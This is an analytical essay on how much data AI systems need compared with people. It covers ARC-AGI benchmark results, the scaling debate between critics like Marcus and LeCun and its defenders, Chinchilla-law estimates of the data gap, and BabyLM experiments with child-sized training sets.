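The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on these tests can differ more than a thousandfold in cost. They differ at least as much in prior knowledge, so each way of reaching a high score needs its own assessment.

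A program search proposes many possible rules, runs them on the examples and keeps those that fit. It needs no data beyond the puzzle itself. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles this way, without any neural network, for $0.000035 a puzzle. The designers supply the knowledge by writing the operations and pattern detectors by hand. DeepMind's researchers had objected to the critics' character-drawing program for the same reason. The objection is weaker here because ARC permits built-in knowledge of objects and geometry as long as it goes no further than an infant's.

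A language model can also write the candidate programs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* credits Ryan Greenblatt with scoring 43% on ARC-AGI-1 in June 2024, using thousands of candidates per puzzle at a cost of $40,000. Chollet's formula does not penalize this because checking guesses against the same three examples yields no new data. The objection to excluding imagined games from a game player's practice applies here too. The language model's pretraining should also be counted, to the extent that it was relevant.

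**Training on similar puzzles.** The 2025 winners, a team from Nvidia, relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), although Chollet had wanted puzzles for which nobody could produce new data at will. The team also used test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights on the examples in each new puzzle before answering it. Test-time training is real learning from a few examples, but a system trained on generated puzzles clearly gains skill through added experience, so the combined score is a poor measure of how efficiently it learns.

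The companies' models may have had similar help. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones, millions of times. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that something like this happened with the first two versions, by accident or design. It cites a transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly took 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta, a code that ARC's files use but the prompt had not mentioned. This shows that Gemini had seen ARC material in training, but it doesn't show how much that improved its score.

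Small networks trained only on the puzzles come closest to a fair test of deep learning's sample efficiency, because they start from random weights and the number of examples they learn from is small and known. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer on about a thousand puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The run took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the model solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million weights that repeatedly revises its answer, did about equally well. CompressARC goes further and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. ARC Prize gives its score as between 20% and 34%.

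A network can therefore learn something useful from three or four examples with no earlier training, which few people would have expected in 2019. But these networks have not learned to solve the puzzles in general. On ARC-AGI-2, Vakde's network scored 7%, the Tiny Recursive Model about 8% and CompressARC about 4%. Vakde points out that the first version's training puzzles contain every concept its evaluation puzzles require, which makes generalization easier. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, more than the 2025 winner, whose network was about fifty times larger. This shows that a good score doesn't require pretraining on text, though training "from scratch" can still involve a large supply of generated puzzles.

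A reasoning model gets the same examples or the same game as a person, and counting only the data in the prompt, its sample efficiency has reached human level on these puzzles. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had defined beating the test as matching human action efficiency across private games that the system had never seen. Astra did this on the semi-private set within six months. The competition uses a separate, more closely guarded set, on which the best score in December was still 72.56%, but entrants could not use models of Astra's size.

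If training is counted from a blank start, nothing has changed, because Astra needed a vast amount of it before playing its first game. Chollet's formula requires knowing how much of that training was relevant, which no outsider can measure. ARC Prize made the private games unlike the public ones, which limits the value of practicing on the public games, but it cannot tell whether a company has trained a model on thousands of other games in the same style.

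ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand, and used them to keep track of the game and plan. Lake and colleagues had said that people learn quickly because they build models of this kind. Astra's notes are better evidence than a score would be that a trained network can build such models too, but they don't prove that the written rules guided its moves.

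### Real weaknesses or a moving target

Each time AI systems mastered one version of its benchmark, ARC Prize released another that they failed. Each new version may have exposed a weakness that the last one missed, or the designers may be building tests around whatever current models do badly, which they could keep doing for as long as models are worse than people at anything.

ARC Prize's statements partly support the second reading. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions as models improve. But the benchmark's designers chose games that people could solve and rejected those that random play could win too easily, rather than simply collecting tasks that models failed. In 2019, before models had solved the puzzles, Chollet had already listed the fixed format as a weakness and suggested scoring solvers by how much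 feedback they needed to solve a puzzle reliably. The third version, which is interactive, carries out much of that plan.

If a new version of the benchmark exposes a real weakness, systems that passed the previous version by a narrow method should fail the new one. This happened with ARC-AGI-2, where the small networks' scores fell by more than four-fifths while people could still solve the puzzles.

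The weakness should also persist when the test is run differently, and ARC-AGI-3 looks less convincing on this point. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning between moves and condense its history. The setup therefore explains some of the failure, but not most of it, because tripling even the 13.33% that Sol had scored on the easier public games gives only 40%. Running Claude Opus 4.6 inside special software from a team at Duke University had also raised its score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but left it at 0% in another.

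Finally, if the puzzles expose a general weakness, it should also show up outside the test. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict anything else. The foundation now argues that they do, because o3's result in late 2024 came shortly before AI agents became widely useful for programming. That is one case, and a result on ARC-AGI-3 points the other way. In July 2026 The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called Sol's 7.8% on that test "scandalous", but the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that such tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

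Both readings are partly right. The later versions did reveal things that people could do and models could not, and at least some of those failures were more than quirks of the test. But ARC Prize releases a new version when the old one is no longer difficult, so a low score at launch is almost guaranteed and cannot show how far models are from human ability overall. How long scores stay low is more informative. Measured by the competition's threshold, they stayed low for five years on the first version and 21 months on the second. On the third, they stayed low for less than six months.

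ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

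## What large language models did to the predicted limits

The models with the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 are general language models. Their developers trained a general-purpose architecture on a simple task with more and more text, an approach the critics had advised against. Supporters expected it to overcome the predicted limits one after another. Between 2019 and 2024, the two sides argued about this largely by asking each new model questions.

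### The case for scale

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, set out the opposing view in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin". He attributed this to computing getting steadily cheaper while researchers plan as if the amount they have will stay the same. Building in what people know about chess or speech helps over a single project, but slightly later far more computation is available, and search and learning can use it in a way that hand-built knowledge cannot.

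Sutton's argument is about computation, and a method can follow his advice while wasting huge numbers of examples. He could accept the gap claim in full and still think that building in the missing ingredients was a poor research plan. A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks responded in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that people had designed image networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture, so the networks still relied on human knowledge. Some datasets also contained billions of examples where a person might need a handful, and Brooks took this as a sign that something was missing.

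The scaling hypothesis is more specific. In a strong version from 2020, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that once researchers have an architecture that keeps improving with size, training ever larger networks on ever more data will produce increasingly sophisticated behaviour that nobody designed. For language, the argument depends on the training task, which is to predict the next word. A model can at first reduce its error by learning spelling and common phrases, but eventually the remaining errors are in places where the next word depends on how the world works. To continue "She left the ice cream in the sun, and an hour later it had", it helps to know that the sun melts ice cream. Better prediction therefore requires some knowledge of the world, but the argument cannot show how much of that knowledge text contains or how much training will extract.

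### GPT-3 as an answer to the critics

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was the first prominent test of the predicted limits. Brown and colleagues trained it on about 300 billion tokens and then gave it each new task only through the prompt. It answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with more examples. When given examples of addition, it solved every two-digit problem, 80% of three-digit problems and about a quarter of four-digit problems.

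"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues, was a reply to the critics, whether or not it was meant as one. The critics had compared a network's entire training with the little practice a person needs for a new task. With GPT-3, OpenAI supplied the data once, in pretraining, and a user could then set up a new task with a few examples. DeepMind researchers had predicted something like this in 2017, when they wrote that slow training could produce a network that adapts quickly.

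Marcus argued in 2018, using the example of a "schmister", that deep learning had no mechanism for learning a concept from a definition. A small experiment by Brown and colleagues bore directly on this claim. They told GPT-3 that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence using the word. The model wrote about a little sister who got excited and started doing "these crazy farduddles". They tried only a few invented words and judged the sentences informally, but a network with no built-in symbols had used a new word sensibly after reading one definition, which Marcus had said such networks could not do.

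### Does a prompt teach a task or select one?

Critics could answer that GPT-3 had not learned anything from the prompt. A few sample trivia questions can only show a model that the user wants short factual answers, not who wrote *Middlemarch*, so the seven points GPT-3 gained from examples must have come mostly from knowledge it already had.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether models learned a task from the examples in their prompts. They replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative". If the models were learning the task this way, accuracy should have fallen sharply, but it barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3. The examples helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to format them.

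Jerry Wei and colleagues later reversed the labels consistently, so that every positive review was labeled "negative" and vice versa (*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, 2023). Small models kept answering as their pretraining suggested, but large models followed the reversal, which means they had picked up a rule from the prompt that contradicted their pretraining. This differs from the earlier result with random labels but is compatible with it, because random labels contain no rule to pick up, so falling back on prior knowledge is the sensible response to them.

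The 2026 experiment by Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich most clearly separates learning from context from selecting something learned in pretraining. Their model had seen no human language in pretraining, so it must have learned English from the text it was reading. That took a million bytes, which suggests that when a commercial model picks up a task from five examples, most of the speed comes from having seen something similar before, as it does when an adult learns a new card game in five minutes.

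Large language models learned something about arithmetic that was more general than a list of sums but less general than the method. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model was not just looking up the answers. But Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) reported in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* that similar models did better on arithmetic problems whose numbers were common in their training data. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common numbers than for the least common. A model that had mastered addition would add uncommon numbers as well as common ones.

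### Six questions for GPT-3

Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published the best-known list of GPT-3's failures in August 2020. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran their prompts. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) contains six short situations with the model's absurd continuations. They concluded that GPT-3 learned "correlations between words, and nothing more", and that more data would make such systems more fluent but not more trustworthy.

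In the most famous failure, a character adds grape juice to cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead". Marcus and Davis thought it did so because stories with those phrases often end that way. They also showed that GPT-3 gave the right answer when a longer prompt turned the story into a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. Optimists took such cases as proof that the model had the knowledge. Marcus and Davis replied that a user can't tell in advance which wording will work, which is a fair objection to relying on a system even if it has the knowledge.

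In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave an updated GPT-3 the same six prompts. The table shows the answers he reported in *My Bet* (2022), along with what appears to be the earliest published success.

| Situation | GPT-3, 2020 | Updated GPT-3, June 2022 | Earliest published success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice gets into cranberry juice | The drinker dies | The drinker takes a sip to check the taste | Updated GPT-3, June 2022 |
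| A dining table is wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half | Take off the table's legs | Updated GPT-3, March 2022 |
| A lawyer's suit is stained, but a stylish bathing suit is clean | Wears the bathing suit to court | Wears it, with an apology to the court | GPT-4, 2023 |
| Janet wants to buy Jack a top, but he has one | "He will get a top" | "He will like a bottom" | GPT-4, 2023 |
| Clothes are still at the dry cleaner's; where are they? | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's | Updated GPT-3, June 2022 |
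| Someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette | It keeps falling on the floor, and he founds a cremation association | The ash makes the drink more bitter | Updated GPT-3, March 2022 |

Alexander scored the updated model at 4.5 out of 6. It also correctly answered five to seven of nine prompts that its predecessor, GPT-2, had failed in an earlier essay by Marcus. Alexander allowed that people might have some kind of intelligence that these models lacked, but he argued that Marcus's examples couldn't be evidence of it because each new model solved most of the previous model's problems. The 2023 LessWrong post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 had answered all 15 prompts correctly.

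Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded to Alexander by rerunning their whole collection of tests, of which the six were a small part. The original model had passed 71 of 157 tests (45%), and the updated one passed 40 of 80 (50%). They observed that Alexander could only have found improvement, because every prompt he tested was one the old model had got wrong. Some answers had become worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log if six are there, two leave and three join, GPT-3 had correctly answered seven in 2020, but its successor gave five.

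They were right about that, though their own article had distorted the picture in the opposite direction. It showed readers six examples, all failures, when the model had passed nearly half of the full set. They also graded strictly, failing an otherwise sensible answer about eating soup without a spoon because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork. They acknowledged that the 2022 model made subtler mistakes and rambled much less, but those improvements hardly affect a count of passes and failures.

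The rerun also weakens the claim in Alexander's title that "AI size solves flubs". OpenAI had not said that the updated model was larger, but it had fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by about 40 contractors and on their rankings of the system's responses. This taught the model to treat a prompt as a request, and some of the old failures may have come from not doing so. The wording of a prompt also still mattered. GPT-2 and Alexander's model both completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Alexander defended the answer because an American writing in English would be unlikely to mention speaking it. When he reworded the prompt to be about the person's most likely first language, the model answered English.

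The six failures accurately described GPT-3 in 2020, but later models answered the individual questions correctly by 2023 at the latest. Those models were trained with human feedback as well as more data, so their success does not show that more text alone would have been enough. Six questions are also too few to show that a system is trustworthy.

### Published answers and hidden teachers

Once a critic publishes a question, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, describes why the economist Gary Smith thought OpenAI had done this. In March 2022 he found that GPT-3 gave sensible answers to questions it had answered badly in January, and to some of the 2020 prompts. Other answers seemed to improve overnight. Asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, the model gave no clear choice one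 day and chose the match the next. Smith concluded that contractors were rewriting the answers by hand.

OpenAI denied this, and Smith withdrew the claim. A commenter offered a simpler explanation, that the model picks each word partly at random and so can answer the same question differently each time. The commenter asked the campfire question repeatedly and got some answers that favored the match and others that allowed the bat. The same randomness affects every test that asks a question only once, including most of the tests on both sides of this dispute.

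Accidental exposure is harder to rule out. Readers of the GPT-4 post suspected that the famous prompts were in GPT-4's training data. One reader doubted that this would help, since the articles reproduced GPT-3's wrong answers. But Marcus and Davis had also explained under several of the prompts what a sensible answer would be, and Alexander's post included some correct answers. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, and Marcus argued that without this information nobody could explain the model's successes or predict its failures.

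The usual way to check for memorization is to change the details of a question. Alexander tried a similar new question alongside each old one and found no sign that OpenAI had patched the model's answers to the originals. A reader who reworded a couple of the prompts for GPT-4 reported that it did just as well. These checks make memorization an unlikely explanation for most of the improvement, but they were small and informal.

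### One answer and a general ability

A correct answer can also be genuine but weak evidence of understanding. The 2022 rerun contains several versions of the same situations, and the updated GPT-3 handled them inconsistently. It correctly predicted that stirring lemonade with a cigarette would leave ash in it and that a cookie would disintegrate, but it wrote that a napkin fell apart and "got all over my shirt". It identified bleach in cranberry juice as dangerous, then answered that suntan lotion would have no effect on the taste. A person who understood one of these cases would understand the others, so the model had passed the famous version without having the ability that version was supposed to test.

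No one appears to have published a rerun of the full collection on a recent model, so it is unclear whether today's systems would still fail some variations, although they would certainly do far better than 50%. Newer tests suggest that a different kind of unreliability persists. In the board-game study by Guo and colleagues, language agents could state a sound principle and then make moves that did not follow it.

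Failures need to be interpreted as cautiously as successes. Soon after GPT-4's release, Marcus complained that it couldn't understand the word "third". Readers of the LessWrong post found that it could pick out the third item in a list and the third word of a sentence, but failed when they asked for the third letter of the third word. Several blamed the fact that language models receive text as tokens, which usually cover several letters each. If they were right, the mistake reflected the model's limited access to individual letters more than a missing concept of "third".

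The psychologist Steven Pinker thought that both sides were misusing the prompts. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters…*, he treated them as tests of the hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does, and counted its failures as evidence against it. On this view, a machine might later match people by other means, as aeroplanes match birds, so a new release would not automatically refute the missing-ingredient claim. But if failures are evidence against the hypothesis, later successes must be some evidence for it, and a defender can ask which failures would remain if the model had received as much auditory and visual input as a person.

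By mid-2022 the two camps disagreed less than their tone suggested. In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus called Alexander's argument true as far as it went. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined to bet that critics wouldn't find many problems in the next model, because he expected they would. They still disagreed about whether continual new failures pointed to one underlying defect or just to a system that was still improving.

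### LeCun and the object on the table

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun made a prediction that is much easier to check. He described putting an object on a table and then pushing the table. Everyone knows the object will move too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," LeCun said. He concluded that a model trained on text would never learn it, not even "your GPT 5000".

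Yann LeCun said in 2022 that even "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 could do this kind of reasoning with ease a year after LeCun's remark, and an earlier model may already have managed it. LeCun's original example no longer works as a test because transcripts of the interview, including the answer, are online. But variations are easy to invent, such as a vase on a cart or a phone on a tray, and current models have no trouble with simple ones in text.

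LeCun set no limit on data or model size, so his prediction can already be judged. GPT-4 is an imperfect test of what text can teach, because OpenAI also trained it to handle images. DeepSeek V3.2 is a better test because it works only with text. It won most of the levels it attempted in the games that Botos and colleagues used, where it had to work out from written descriptions how objects affected one another.

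LeCun's mistake was to look for a text that explains the fact. A model doesn't need one if it has read thousands of stories in which waiters carry trays, carts carry luggage and someone bumps a table and spills the coffee. Together these passages contain the rule, though none states it. This is what one would expect from his own cake analogy, and in the 2022 interview he called learning by prediction "unbelievably successful" for language.

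He thought text was too limited a source and wanted machines to learn from video. Video was harder, he explained, because a network can assign a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 possible next words, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a film. The evidence still supports this point. In the Atari tests by Fu and colleagues in 2026, models that received images often misjudged which way things were moving. His general claim about prediction has held up better than his specific claim that text could never teach certain things.

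### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

In his most quoted essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022), Marcus argued that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits". He cited studies of models larger than GPT-3, which had found that gains were faltering in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also noted that OpenAI's scaling laws measured only how well a model predicts words, so they did not guarantee comprehension. As in 2018, he recommended systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods.

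Some of his examples were already out of date. He repeated the grape-juice failure from 2020 without testing the updated model. Three months later that model gave Alexander a sensible answer, though Davis and Marcus graded the answer they received as flawed. Other examples involved unusual scenes, such as an apple that a network labelled an iPod because of a handwritten sign, or a stop sign that a Tesla missed because a person was holding it. A later system shows little by getting the same picture right, and a car should be judged by its record on the road.

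Marcus also wrote that deep learning on its own "continues to struggle even in domains as orderly as arithmetic", citing the study by Razeghi and colleagues. That was true then, but within about three years systems built on language models were solving olympiad problems. The 2025 LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* credits reasoning models' ability to check their own work, and describes these models as language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning. So if the wall was a limit on reasoning and common sense, deep learning got past it. Marcus was right that making GPT-3 larger would not be enough. He had expected the missing piece to be symbols, but in these cases the addition that mattered most was more training.

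The essay deserves credit for checking the other side's forecasts. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that deep learning would do better within five years. Six years later, Marcus wrote that not one radiologist had lost a job to it. Job losses are an imperfect test of Hinton's prediction, because a program can read scans well without being able to do the rest of the job. But his advice only made sense if the jobs were going to disappear, and following it would have been a serious mistake.

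The essay's NetHack example held true much longer than the rest. NetHack is a 1987 game that generates a new dungeon every time, so memorized moves are of little use. In a 2021 competition, a program made entirely of hand-written rules outscored the best deep learning entry by about three to one. Marcus suspected that success required reasoning about things in the game and how they relate, which networks did badly in new situations. The training data for language models since then presumably includes plenty of NetHack advice. Yet in December 2025, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), with LeCun as a guest, included a segment on why the game was "still impossible".

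## How large the data gap remains

Language models got past many of the predicted limits by training on more text, so their success is not evidence against the claim that they need far more data than people do. Critics who were wrong about what such systems could achieve may still be right about this. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, takes roughly this view in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He accepts that models have become very capable but doubts that they have become much better at learning from limited data.

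### A lifetime of words and a training run

Patel estimates that a person who hears and sees 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total and 200 trillion is a million times, so his description of the gap as "close to a million fold" fits the upper part of his range.

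These blank-start counts compare how much data each learner received, which is not quite the same as how much each needed to reach a given level, because the two end up with different abilities. A leading model can answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and Hungarian grammar, and by 2022 language models were better than people at predicting the next word of a text. Some of the extra data went toward that breadth, so the ratios may overstate the difference in efficiency, though they understate it for abilities that models still lack.

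### Why size alone would not close the gap

People may need less data than models simply because their brains are bigger, since larger networks learn more from the same text. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, while Patel estimates that the largest models have roughly 5 trillion weights.

Patel answers this with a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, in what researchers call the Chinchilla paper. It predicts a model's error, or loss, from its number of weights N and its number of training tokens D:

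loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error added by having a small model, and the third is the error added by having little data. Because the terms are summed, a larger model reduces the second but not the third.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. With compute fixed, the best balance of size and data is the point where a small shift in either direction no longer reduces the loss. At that point, a × A/Nᵃ equals b × B/Dᵇ, so the size penalty (A/Nᵃ) is b/a times the data penalty (B/Dᵇ). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28, which makes the size penalty about 0.82 times the data penalty.

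Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. Its size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can grow to 1.82 times its old value before the loss is back where it started. Because the data penalty shrinks only as D to the power 0.28, the model can then manage with less data by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this factor to about 10. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues found problems with the original fit and re-estimated a and b at about 0.35 and 0.37, which gives a factor of about 7. By the original formula, an infinitely large network trained on a person's 200 million words would predict text only as well as an ordinary, well-balanced network trained on 1.7 billion tokens, far fewer than the 300 billion used to train GPT-3.

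The same formula gives the savings for other cases.

| Starting model | New size | Data saved, original fit | Data saved, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best balance of size and data | 20 times larger, about one weight per synapse | 4.5-fold | 4.1-fold |
| Best balance of size and data | Infinite | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |
| A tenth of the best size, ten times the best amount of data | Infinite | about 200-fold | about 160-fold |

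The last row matters because developers often train smaller models on more data than is ideal, to make them cheaper to run. Such models use data inefficiently by design, and making them larger would save much more data than Patel's figure suggests. Even a 200-fold saving would only shrink a 50,000-fold gap to 250-fold.

The calculation has other weak points. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models with 70 million to 16 billion weights, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A person's 200 million words are far below that range of data and today's training runs are far above it, while an infinite model is outside the range of sizes. The formula also assumes that the model sees each text once, and its constants describe one way of training one kind of network, so a better method could change them. Patel's conclusion that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether"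 is a fair reading, but the calculation cannot show whether different training could put neural networks on that curve too.

### The case that most of the gap is an illusion

Some defenders of deep learning think a fair comparison would remove most of the gap. They first object to the baseline, because counting the words a child hears leaves out everything the child sees and touches at the same time.

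How much sensory experience adds to a person's data depends greatly on how it is counted. In 2024 LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has received over 50 times as much data through the eyes as a training set of 10 trillion tokens contains. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibers by 10 bytes a second and 16,000 waking hours. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest about 10 bits a second per fiber, an eighth of his figure, and a person's two eyes see mostly the same things. With those corrections, a 12-year-old's eyes have still sent the brain perhaps 15 times as much information as a training set of 40 trillion tokens contains. Patel puts all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The estimates differ so much because most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and nobody knows how much of it to leave out of the count.

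Both Patel and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reply that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes thinks vision makes up more than 99% of sensory data, so blind people do without nearly all of it. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. These are good reasons to doubt that the volume of sensory data explains human learning. They don't show that text alone is enough, because blind children also handle physical objects, such as the cups they drink from.

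Evolution is the other possible source of uncounted training. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. The genome's 3 billion letters need even less space, about 0.75 gigabytes at two bits each. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good goals to learn from. The genome's small size rules out inheriting anything like a full set of weights. But a short description can specify a strong prior, as with the random process that generated Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's artificial training sequences. A small genome could therefore still give a child a large head start.

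Byrnes argues that no known algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He includes the 18 years because he accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with the whole training of a self-driving car. One defender replied that there was a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged relative of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. Success would answer only part of the objection, because two years is far more than 30 hours.

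The defenders also point to methods that developers of language models have hardly used, such as the model-based learning that let EfficientZero learn from so little real play. In 2025 Hafner and colleagues trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without letting it play the game. It learned to predict what would happen next, then practiced in the simulation this gave it. It outperformed earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. Language models, however, do most of their trial-and-error learning in domains such as programming, where running the real code takes less computation and is more accurate than predicting the result. Nobody has yet built a learned simulation broad enough to train a general language model in.

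Developers can also get more out of each document, which they had little reason to try while text was plentiful. Repeating the same text up to four times in training reduces error almost as much as using new text each time. Yang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of related documents in a training set, trained a model to write one document of a pair from the other, and used it to produce new text. This gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have given. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns that changed according to hidden rules. The network then learned from ordinary text about one and a half times as fast, and benefited more than a network first trained on ten times as many tokens of web text.

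Byrnes considers such techniques useful but irrelevant to a comparison with people, for the same reason that he would count imagined games. The defenders concede that nearly all their remedies save data by using more computation.

The savings are also too small to close the gap. An infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of 8.5, and reading each text four times would reduce it by a factor of about 4. A generous assumption for synthetic text is a factor of 20. Multiplied together, these savings come to less than 700, which would still leave Patel's gap at a factor of roughly 70 to 1,500. They are unlikely to multiply fully, because rereading and rewriting both reuse the same documents. Better priors, richer senses, model-based learning and the models' greater breadth would have to account for the rest, and although they might, no one has shown this with measurements.

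### Networks trained on a child's share of words

The BabyLM competition, which academic and industry researchers have run since 2023, avoids part of this problem. It fixes the amount of text at roughly what a child hears and measures how good a model becomes. One track allows 100 million words, about as many as a child has heard by age 13, and another allows 10 million. Models can train on the text repeatedly, but since 2025 the organizers have limited them to about ten passes.

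The main test of grammar, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model got 81% right after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and a group's majority verdict is right about 96% of the time.

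That model, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words, and it won the 2024 round. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version trained by the organizers still outscored the best new entry in the 100-million-word track, averaging 63.0 to 58.4 on the language tasks. In the smaller track, a new entry came out ahead, 58.3 to 57.3. The fourth round added Dutch and Chinese. By September 2026 the best English BLiMP score in its multilingual track was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

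On BLiMP, some of the 2025 models did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which had trained on far more text. That comparison overstates their ability, because their other results were much weaker. They scored below people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, even after extra training on up to 10,000 examples per task. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, they scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. They also could not reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt, so Charpentier and colleagues had to give up their hope of replacing some of the extra training with prompts. The researchers cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for learning from a prompt appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least twelve times the number of words a person takes in by adulthood.

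Even in grammar, networks fail seriously at forming some questions, which the average score doesn't reflect. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. A learner who moved the first auxiliary verb instead would produce "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" Children hear few sentences that rule this out, and linguists have long argued about whether children need inborn knowledge of grammar to avoid the error. Bazin and colleagues report that networks did hardly better than chance on such questions, even when the training text was increased from 10 to 50 million words. Children have adult-like grammar by about five, after hearing some 50 million words.

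Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models have shown neither that a child could learn grammar without inborn knowledge of language nor that a child could not. They also question how childlike the training is. A network that reads 100 million words ten times processes a billion words in total, and only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's winning training set was speech addressed to children. Surprisingly, networks trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as networks trained on that much Wikipedia, although a child-oriented mixture worked better in another comparison. These networks may not be learning what children learn from being spoken to.

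### Learning from what an infant sees

In August 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) summarized a feature in *MIT Technology Review* based on interviews with researchers. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, said that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing around 10 to 30 million words, whereas a GPT-2 model trained on 30 million words is "a nonsense generator". This is compatible with the good BLiMP scores, because picking the better of two sentences is much easier than writing a sensible one. GPT-2 also dates from 2019, and BabyLM entrants have found designs that work better with small amounts of text.

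*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, including Frank, 2026) tested whether sight makes up for the shortage of words. The researchers trained two types of network on 863 hours of video and speech from cameras that infants and toddlers wore on their heads. The networks then had to match words and short sentences to pictures, and the test used only words that appeared in the training recordings. They scored 50.5% and 53.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

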